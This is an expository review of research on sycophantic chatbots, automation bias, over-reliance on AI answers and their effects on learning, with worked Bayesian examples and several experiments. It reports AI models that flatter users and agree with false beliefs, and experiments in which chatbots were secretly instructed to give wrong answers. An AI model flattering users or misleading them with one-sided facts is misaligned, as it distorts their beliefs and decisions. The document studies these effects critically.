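In the third experiment, some sycophantic chatbots presented facts that supported the person's view, and others only expressed approval. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, while the approval accounted for people's enjoyment. This suggests that ignoring compliments isn't enough to protect people from being swayed. For example, a model could tell the programmer, "You were right to subtract one, because Python numbers list items from 0." The programmer can confirm that Python numbers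 items this way, but that fact doesn't show that subtracting one was right.

The control group talked about pets, so its members didn't state their views on gun control. People may become more certain just by stating their case, as the jam tasters did when they wrote down reasons. But the people who talked to the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots all discussed gun control, so the difference between those two groups comes from the chatbots' replies.

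A chatbot that is only as agreeable as ChatGPT may do less damage. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 decision tasks and a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT. The chatbot was sycophantic on average, as 85% of the 249 experts in a separate survey had predicted, but talking to it made people's choices less extreme. One possible reason is that a reply can favour the user's side and still mention a drawback the user hadn't considered. Rathje and colleagues got their strongest results from chatbots instructed to take a side, so those results show the effects sycophancy can have but don't measure how much of it people encounter in everyday use.

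### What agreement is worth

When a model agrees with a person, how much their confidence should rise depends more on how often the model agrees when they are wrong than on how often it agrees when they are right.

A model's agreement is weak evidence that a belief is correct if the model also agrees with most false beliefs. For example, if 100 people each hold a different belief, are each 60% sure of it, and judge their confidence well, 60 of them are right and 40 are wrong. A model that agrees with 95% of correct beliefs and 90% of false ones would agree with 57 of the people who are right and 36 of those who are wrong. Of these 93 people, 57 are right, or 61%, so hearing the model agree should raise a person's confidence only from 60% to 61%.

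If these people believed the model agrees with only 30% of false beliefs, they would expect it to agree with 57 people who are right and 12 who are wrong. They would then take its agreement to mean they had an 83% chance of being right (57 out of 69). Their reasoning would be correct, but they would be about 20 points too confident because they underestimated how often the model agrees with false beliefs.

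The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. If *p* is the person's confidence beforehand, *a* is how often the model agrees with correct beliefs, and *b* is how often it agrees with false ones, then their confidence after it agrees should be

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With *p* = 0.60, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.90, this is 0.57/0.93, or 0.61. Changing *b* to 0.30 gives 0.57/0.69, or 0.83. When *a* and *b* are equal, the result is always *p*, because a listener that agrees equally often with everyone provides no information.

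Disagreement from such a model would be more informative than agreement. It disagrees with only 3 of the 60 people who are right and 4 of the 40 who are wrong, so someone who hears it disagree should lower their confidence in their answer from 60% to 43%, whereas agreement should raise it by only one point. However, the model would disagree with only 7% of people.

These rates are made up, and real ones will vary by model and subject. Cheng and colleagues' figure of 51% is a rough estimate of *b* for personal conflicts, if the forum's readers were right. Combined with an assumed 95% for *a*, it would justify raising confidence from 60% to 74%. So agreement from the models they tested may have been some evidence that the user was right, but weaker evidence than agreement from a friend who is willing to object.

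The error grows if people keep asking. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of someone who revises their beliefs perfectly in response to evidence. They tell a chatbot that they may have found a secret pattern in stock market data, and it agrees. Now more confident, they propose a bolder version, and it agrees again. Even this ideal reasoner can become increasingly confident in a false belief. The figures above show one way this might happen. If the people who moved to 83% treat a second "yes" as equally strong new evidence, they reach 94%. With the chatbot's true rates, two independent agreements would justify only 63%, and a second reply in the same conversation is unlikely to be independent.

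Users can reduce the risk that the model simply agrees with them by not saying which answer they favour. For example, a programmer can ask which positions `range(4)` visits without saying what they expect. They can also run the line to check the answer.

### Why people prefer to be agreed with

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more eager to use it again, even though they had become less willing to apologise.

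People still prefer sycophantic chatbots after trying the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. Many participants seem to have chosen a companion rather than an adviser, which is reasonable for conversation but a poor way to find mistakes.

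People may find a chatbot less respectful when it doesn't flatter them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot at 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. Discussions with the objective chatbot were still longer on average, at 3.57 exchanges compared with 3.28.

Cheng and colleagues point out that training models on users' ratings tends to reward sycophancy. Developers also have little commercial reason to remove it, because it brings people back.

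### What developers ask of their models

Developers have nevertheless written rules against it. By 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, included rules against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. Under the spec, the facts in an answer should also stay the same however the user phrases the question, so a model should not tell one person that films are getting longer and another that they are getting shorter. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 11 that Cheng and colleagues tested that year, so a written rule does not guarantee how a model behaves.

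Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also warns against flattery and against encouraging reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can provide it, but it should respond differently if they have said they want to improve their skills. Under this rule, a programmer who types only "fix this" will get a corrected line, because nothing in the message suggests that they want anything else.

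Study modes let people make that choice in advance. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025 that asks guiding questions and gives hints before solutions. Users can switch it off at any time. Anthropic introduced a similar learning mode for Claude the same year. Eleftheriou's hint chatbot works in much the same way, so its advantage on the coin puzzle is encouraging for study modes, but that result comes from one session with about 20 people per group and no later test. Eleftheriou and colleagues also mention Iris, a programming tutor that gives hints and counter-questions instead of full solutions. Students reported that it was effective and made them more confident, but these reports don't measure how much they learned.

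People may not want a chatbot that asks them questions, even when they have chosen to use one. After their experiment with the diary, Park and colleagues released a chatbot that helped prospective graduate students think about their research interests and whether a particular professor would suit them. Although the opening screen invited users to describe their interests, in 150 of the 223 conversations they said nothing about themselves and typically left after roughly three questions about the professor. In the other 73, they discussed their own work and sent an average of six messages. One user, who wanted to know whether a professor would be a good fit, eventually asked the chatbot why it kept asking questions.

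## Over-reliance and automation bias

Explaining a problem to a model does little good if the person then accepts a wrong reply. Long before chatbots, psychologists studied a similar difficulty in aircraft cockpits, where computers had begun to display warnings and instructions. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues found that people often followed these computers even when accurate instruments in front of them showed something else, which the researchers called automation bias.

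*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) quotes the definition of automation bias that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, which covers errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, they follow the machine instead of checking. Acting on a wrong instruction is an error of commission, while missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it is an error of omission.

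### Gauges that were always right

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a classic experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft in eight sessions of about eight minutes each. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events in all. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and the gauges were always accurate.

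The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows how many events the average student got right.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Students without the aid were given no wrong instructions. The students with the aid still did better overall because it was right so often.

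Participants followed the aid even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average, they estimated that it caught 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. Those who felt that the aid took over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. So people can doubt a machine in general and still fail to check it when they need to.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

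Skitka's team also tried to prevent these errors in a second experiment with 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no detectable difference, nor did giving students a co-pilot or telling them in training that they must check. Warning students about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but didn't reduce errors of omission. A line under a chatbot's text box telling people to check its answers is much like the word "Verify", so it may not help much either.

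The students were busy with the joystick, whereas someone talking to a chatbot usually has nothing else to do, so the cockpit results may not apply to chatbots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reports that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer in medical scans.

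### Four ways of relying on a machine

Researchers use several other terms for reliance on machines that are easy to confuse with automation bias. The table applies each term to the programmer whose loop skips the last price.

| Term | What the programmer does | Must the model be at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | Suspects the loop, asks the model to list the positions it visits, and uses the list to find the bug | No |
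| Over-reliance | Considers the model's claim that the list of prices is faulty, believes it, and changes the list | Yes |
| Automation bias | Accepts the model's claim that the loop visits all five prices, although a printout on the screen shows only four | Yes |
| Cognitive surrender | Pastes in the code, copies the corrected line, and moves on without reading it | No |

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect predictions from AI. This definition depends only on the result, so it includes people who thought hard and still accepted a wrong prediction. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct predictions, and it can do just as much harm. People sometimes stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is clearly better than they are.

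Jovchevski and colleagues argue that accepting a machine's wrong answer counts as automation bias only if evidence against it was available to the person, since otherwise there was nothing they failed to check. They call the bias weak if the person never looks at that evidence and strong if the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. A programmer who doesn't look at a printout that contradicts the model shows the weak form. One who reads it and decides that the model must know better shows the strong form, which is more worrying in someone trying to reason, because further checking wouldn't help.

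Offloading and surrender differ in who is in charge of the problem. *Cognitive Surrender* (Osmani, 2026), an essay for software engineers, describes offloading as delegating to AI "and still owning the answer". For example, a person using a calculator still has to decide what to add. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines left the reasoning to students, whereas a language model can take over the reasoning too.

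Surrender can also go unnoticed when the model's answer is correct. The programmer who pastes in the corrected line gets a program that prints 28, and so does the one who worked out why the line needed correcting. To detect surrender in an experiment, researchers have to make the model give wrong answers and see who follows them.

### An assistant secretly set to be wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Everyone answered seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, like the one about lilies that double in number every day. People could consult a GPT-4o chatbot beside each puzzle as much as they liked, and they typed their own answers. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. For a puzzle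 like the lily one, the wrong answer would be 30 days.

The first experiment had 359 participants. The 121 without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

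The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it includes the many puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it.

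People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average compared with 65% for people without it. Their confidence was poorly calibrated. About half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers weren't reliably less confident.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, 238 of the 450 earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone in these two experiments had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, chosen at random as the comparison. The table shows the percentage of puzzles answered correctly.

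| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second, no time limit (frequent users) | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second, 30 seconds (frequent users) | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the second experiment, the chatbot figures include only people who opened it at least twice, which makes its effect look larger than in the other rows. Time pressure lowered accuracy in every column. It didn't make people consult the chatbot more often, perhaps because typing a question uses up some of the 30 seconds. It also didn't reliably change how often they followed wrong answers. A correct chatbot was especially helpful to people under time pressure, who would otherwise have got only a third of the puzzles right.

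Pay and feedback made people better at judging the chatbot's answers. People given both rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for people given neither, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, so it is unclear from their experiment which of the two helped.

Wrong advice from the chatbot still reduced accuracy from 64.2% to 45.5% among people with pay and feedback, a loss of 19 points, compared with 12 points among the others. People with pay and feedback rejected the chatbot's advice more often, but it could still hurt their accuracy because they were trying harder and so had more right answers to lose.

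### Who resisted

Across all the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, though, only trust reliably predicted whether people followed the chatbot.

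Intelligence may protect people from over-reliance because those who have already solved the puzzle can see that the chatbot's answer differs from theirs. If so, working alone first would also protect people, as it may have in Zhi and colleagues' experiment. Shaw and Nave did not test this because they did not vary when people could open the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave count the 73% as cognitive surrender and the 20% as cognitive offloading. These labels go further than the evidence, because they inferred them from people's answers. Someone who reasoned carefully about the lilies, made a mistake, and settled on 30 days would count as having surrendered. The experiments do establish over-reliance. They probably also show a good deal of automation bias, since the evidence against a wrong answer was in the puzzle. Anyone could have doubled the lilies on day 30 and seen that they would cover the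 lake on day 31.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response to a question is to decline to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, so language models tend to make them up. Step 3.5 Flash, the model used in the experiments, was almost always wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

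In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from it. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. In the fifth experiment, the AI groups saw the model's answer automatically, as they might above a list of search results.

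| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether or not people had asked for its answer. When no money was at stake, people with AI were right about a third as often as people relying only on memory. The third experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

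Playing for money helped a little, in that people asked the model for fewer answers (4.9 of the six instead of 5.4 in the third experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth) and got more questions right. Reminding them of the stakes before each question made them slightly more willing to decline. But based on the figures in the table, the average person playing for money would have lost 36 to 39 cents with AI and 3 to 8 cents without it. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

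People may have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been because the advice was wrong. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and nobody told them how they were doing. They may well have thought that a program able to discuss almost any film would know the colour of a uniform. A person who believes that they have just learned the answer also has no reason to say "I don't know". These experiments show that deferring led people to wrong answers, but not that the decision to defer was unreasonable.

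Two results are harder to excuse. People with AI got fewer questions right, so some must have given up correct answers they could have remembered. When money was at stake, people given the same wrong advice followed it less, so they seem to have had doubts they didn't bother to act on when a mistake cost nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" if the model were usually right.

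### The case for deferring

Outside experiments with planted errors, following good advice is usually sensible. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that patients reasonably trust doctors, who have training they lack, and that people let calculators do their arithmetic. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when a system is statistically better than the person.

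*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a strong version of this argument, called AI preemptionism. On this view, when a system is reliably better than you at some kind of question, its answer should replace your own reasons, not just add to them. The main support for this view is the track-record argument. If you always follow the system, you will be right as often as it is. If you weigh its answer against your own reasons, you will sometimes overrule it, and unless you are good at spotting its mistakes, you will be right less often.

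Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how people's independent judgment could do more harm than good when a chatbot is usually right. Participants rejected 7.3% of the chatbot's right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. If a much better model gave them 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and they rejected its answers at the same rates, they would reject about 69 of the right answers and only 10 of the wrong ones.

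The same experiment shows how accurate a model has to be before access to it raises people's scores. If the model is right a fraction *p* of the time, and people behave as they did in the experiment, their average score in per cent will be

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*).

People without a chatbot scored 45.8%. People with one would match that average if the model were right about 36% of the time (*p* = 14.3/39.5), so access helps if the model is right more often than that. Even the chatbot in the experiment, which gave wrong answers about half the time, would have raised the average score to about 51%.

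This break-even point is higher for people who do better without help. It is about 53% for people who had pay and feedback in the third experiment, but current models would do far better than that on well-known puzzles. The cockpit aid also helped overall, since students who had it got five more events right despite their errors of omission and commission.

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever the model's accuracy. If they noticed that a model was usually wrong, they might stop consulting it, and access would then do less harm than the formula predicts. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on a model to its accuracy. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is fine for puzzles but not for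 medical or financial decisions.

Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because a system may not have considered something the user knows. A user impressed by its record may assume that it has. Lange proposes that people should normally defer to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back when the question is outside the area where the system has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable source disagrees, or when the user has a reason the system probably didn't take into account. Users can recognise the last situation only if they know their own reasons, so even people who mostly defer would benefit from putting those reasons into words.

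### Better answers without better reasoning

The case for deferring to an accurate model supports using it to get answers, but doesn't show that using it improves reasoning. A patient who follows a doctor's advice may recover sooner without becoming better at diagnosis.

As models improve, people's assisted scores become a worse measure of how well they reason. By the formula above, people who score 45.8% alone would score 55% with a model that is right 60% of the time, 67% with one that is right 90% of the time, and 71% with one that is always right. The gap between their assisted and unassisted scores grows from 9 points to 25 without any assumed improvement in their reasoning. Someone who copied every answer from a perfect model would score 100% without reading the puzzles.

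In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from a system that was right 75% of the time, through simpler or richer displays. With the richer displays, they agreed with the system more often, and the increase was almost the same whether the system was right or wrong. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. But agreeing more often with a system that is usually right tends to raise the number of right decisions, so counting only right decisions could have made their greater trust look like better judgment.

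Better models also make it less worthwhile to check any particular answer. If a model is wrong once in a hundred answers, a careful reader will check 99 good ones for every mistake. Most people will reasonably stop checking, and then be unprepared for the mistake. This is a bigger problem for people who use a model to examine their own reasoning, rather than just to get answers, because they have to judge its replies and will get little practice at this if they almost always accept them.

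A person can also defer to the model on one part of a problem and reason about the rest. The programmer could accept the model's statement that `range(4)` stops at 3, then work out what that means for the five prices. This is offloading, and it can improve both the answer and the reasoning, because the person gets a fact they lacked and still has to use it.

### From puzzles to a person's own problems

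In both sets of experiments, people got a question from a stranger and could ask a machine for the answer without first explaining their own thinking. The experiments are therefore good evidence about people who type "fix this" and weaker evidence about people who use a model as a rubber duck. Someone who has just written out why they think the loop ends at position 4 can compare the reply with their own belief. This could make them harder to mislead, or it could just make them more pleased when the reply agrees with them.

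People also know more about their own problems than about a researcher's puzzles. If a model advises someone to ask their brother for an apology, they may know that he apologised last week. Marcoccia and colleagues mention that people usually give others' advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. People may discount a chatbot's advice about their own family just as much, in which case these experiments overstate how readily they would defer to it.

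The experiments planted errors more often than a current model would make them. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right. People would therefore go wrong less often with these models than in the experiments, but they would be no better at noticing the errors that remain. Shaw and Nave's planted errors were realistic in one respect. They matched people's first guesses, and a sycophantic model will also tend to support the mistake a user was already about to make.

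Other researchers have studied over-reliance with ordinary tasks rather than trick questions. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) in which people researched products with either a search engine or a language model tool. Those with the language model tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where it was often wrong. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people checked facts less and did worse on medical questions when they had AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used a model to work out what was wrong with a patient, and the only errors were those the model made by itself.

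The experiments were also short, and the replies were impersonal. Someone who has discussed their worries with the same chatbot for months may trust it more than a participant who first used it ten minutes earlier, and trust was the best predictor of following wrong answers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that knowing a chatbot is a program may not stop people from responding to it as if it had a human mind. Long use might instead teach people where the model tends to make mistakes, but only if they find out when it has made one.

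Programmers usually find out when a chatbot's advice is wrong, because the program keeps giving the wrong result. This is similar to the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people rejected about twice as many wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that feedback on advice about careers, diet or money may come late, and that such decisions can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. A family quarrel may never have a clear right answer, so researchers couldn't count cases of over-reliance.

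## What people can do afterwards without the model

Suppose a model fixes the programmer's loop, and next week the programmer has to write a similar one for a list of customers without help. To test whether the first conversation makes the second task easier, researchers let some people use a model, take it away, and compare their performance with that of people who never had it.

### Ten minutes with an assistant

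In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 increasingly hard fraction problems, from ones like 5/6 − 1/3 to ones like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). For the first 12, about half of them had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a panel beside the problem, while the control group worked alone. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant disappeared without warning for the last three problems, which everyone did alone.

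People in both groups saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. Their pay didn't depend on their answers. They could press a button to skip a problem, which the researchers treated as a sign of giving up.

The second experiment repeated this with 667 people, and the third gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university admissions test. In both, the control group also had a side panel, which showed solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips and disappeared before the last three problems. This ruled out the possibility that people did worse merely because something had disappeared from their screen.

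The AI groups did better than the control groups while they had the assistant. The table shows what happened on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically reliable except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

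The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Almost anyone could solve three with the assistant, so the exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55% without the exclusions. Liu and colleagues recognised the problem, and in the second experiment they excluded people based on a short test that everyone took without AI. This removed about the same share of each group, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

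The assistant had the right answers, so nobody lost marks here by trusting a wrong one, and a more accurate model would not have prevented the harm. People who copied answers had less practice with fractions than the control group, which might explain why they solved fewer problems. Lost practice is a weaker explanation for the third experiment, because its five reading questions were probably too few to teach anyone much.

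Lower effort might explain more. In each experiment, skipped problems made up about half of the gap and wrong answers the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, but they tested neither idea. Some people may simply have been annoyed to lose a useful tool, whereas the control group lost a panel that had been little use to them.

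The last three problems came straight after the others, so these experiments can't show whether people would still have given up more easily the next day. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of daily use could build up over months or years, but that is a guess based on sessions of about 15 minutes.

### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly used it to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. Another 27% said they had asked for hints or clarifications. They solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's 77% and 7%.

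The remaining 12% said they had not used the assistant at all, and they solved 89%. They scored 12 points higher than the control group, which also worked without help, so they were probably more skilled or more determined from the start. The three easy problems that everyone did beforehand showed no reliable difference between the groups, but such a short test could easily miss one.

If skilled people chose not to use the assistant, fairly skilled people may also have chosen to ask for hints. If so, the hints could have done some harm that these people's skill concealed. Shen and Tamkin's programmers also chose for themselves how to use AI. Even taken at face value, the figures show that people who asked for hints avoided the loss, not that they learned more than people who had no help.

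### Word problems after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* studies what happens when students have a chatbot for years, which a 15-minute experiment can't show. It uses records from ALEKS, a website where more than four million students a year learn mathematics. The records don't show who used a chatbot, so the paper infers chatbot use by comparing two kinds of problem.

A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT and copy the answer back within seconds. Graph problems on ALEKS are harder to give to ChatGPT, because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students started using ChatGPT, they should speed up mainly on word problems, whereas a decline in their ability or a change to the website should affect both kinds of problem.

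The paper estimates the size of that difference with the equation

average log time = *topic* + *quarter* + *β* × *S* × *T*.

The *topic* term accounts for some topics taking longer than others, and the *quarter* term accounts for changes in speed across all topics in a given three-month period. *S* is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. *T* is 0 until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then rises by one each quarter. *β* is therefore the quarterly change in the time students take on word problems, relative to graph problems. Among college students it was −0.0284, a fall of 2.8% per quarter.

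Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by a total of 26.9%. It fell 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders, who have less freedom to use a chatbot. Before ChatGPT, college and high school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the later drop does not continue an earlier trend.

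To check whether students had just become better at word problems, the paper uses 12.2 million response times from a test that places new college students in mathematics courses. Some students take the test at home without supervision, and others take it under supervision. Unsupervised students became 11.6% faster at word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students didn't speed up. If students had really become quicker at word problems, both groups would have sped up.

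The evidence about knowledge is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on a supervised placement test. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 53% now would. The margin of error for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%.

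In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. According to the paper, only AI is likely to explain both this rise and the fall in supervised tests. AI explains the rise well, because students at home can ask a chatbot during the test. But the fall could have a separate cause, such as a decline in students' reading. Weaker readers would do worse on word problems than on graph problems under supervision, whether or not they had studied with AI.

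The study times and the test answers also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who did badly later, as the paper acknowledges. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS. The records are strong evidence that many students hand word problems to a chatbot. It is plausible that this made them worse at mathematics, but mainly because the randomised experiments point the same way.

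### A month of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, recruited 105 people for a four-week study, and 67 of them completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people of the correct answer and removed items it got wrong in testing.

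Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But on the new items at the end of each session, people were 15.3 points less accurate in the fourth week than in the first session. They became worse at spotting fake items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

Each session also began with items that people judged before they talked to the chatbot. On those, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, a difference that could be due to chance. If a month with the chatbot had damaged people's judgment, they should have done much worse at the start of a session as well as at the end. Rani and colleagues think the larger drop at the end may come partly from a short-lived dependence on the chatbot, or from fatigue.

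Fatigue is a serious possibility, and the experiment cannot rule it out because it had no group without AI. People who judge news items in three 40-minute sessions may well become careless by the end of the third, with or without a chatbot. The final part also grew from four items to six after the first session. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot did lasting harm.

The study is better evidence that people learned little. For the items at the start of each session, the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about two points, even though people had already discussed eight items with a well-informed chatbot. An earlier study, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), found much the same after one round of conversations. Among 80 people, accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the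 chatbot's help, but was back at 60% on new items without it.

Some participants in the four-week study nevertheless felt they had learned. The researchers put 18 of the 67 in a group that doubted the chatbot at first but came to trust it. One of them said in the first session that it taught them nothing, but in the last credited it with teaching them to check several sources. The groups are only rough, since the paper uses the same remarks by one participant to illustrate two of them.

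The kinds of question the chatbot asked may have affected how well people did afterwards. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to be slightly less accurate about fake items during the conversation but more accurate about new ones afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). When it asked how confident they were, they tended to be less accurate afterwards (−0.42). But the researchers tested many such correlations, some of which would look convincing by chance, and they did not assign the kinds of question at random.

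### Tutors that hold back the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial that randomly assigned the kind of help students received. Students who practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 later scored 17% below the control group. A third group used a chatbot with instructions designed to protect learning.

According to PsyPost, the trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey. The control group practised with textbooks and class notes. Tech & Learning reports that the plain chatbot would give away answers, while the guarded one had instructions not to. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told the magazine that students may use generative AI "as an answer machine".

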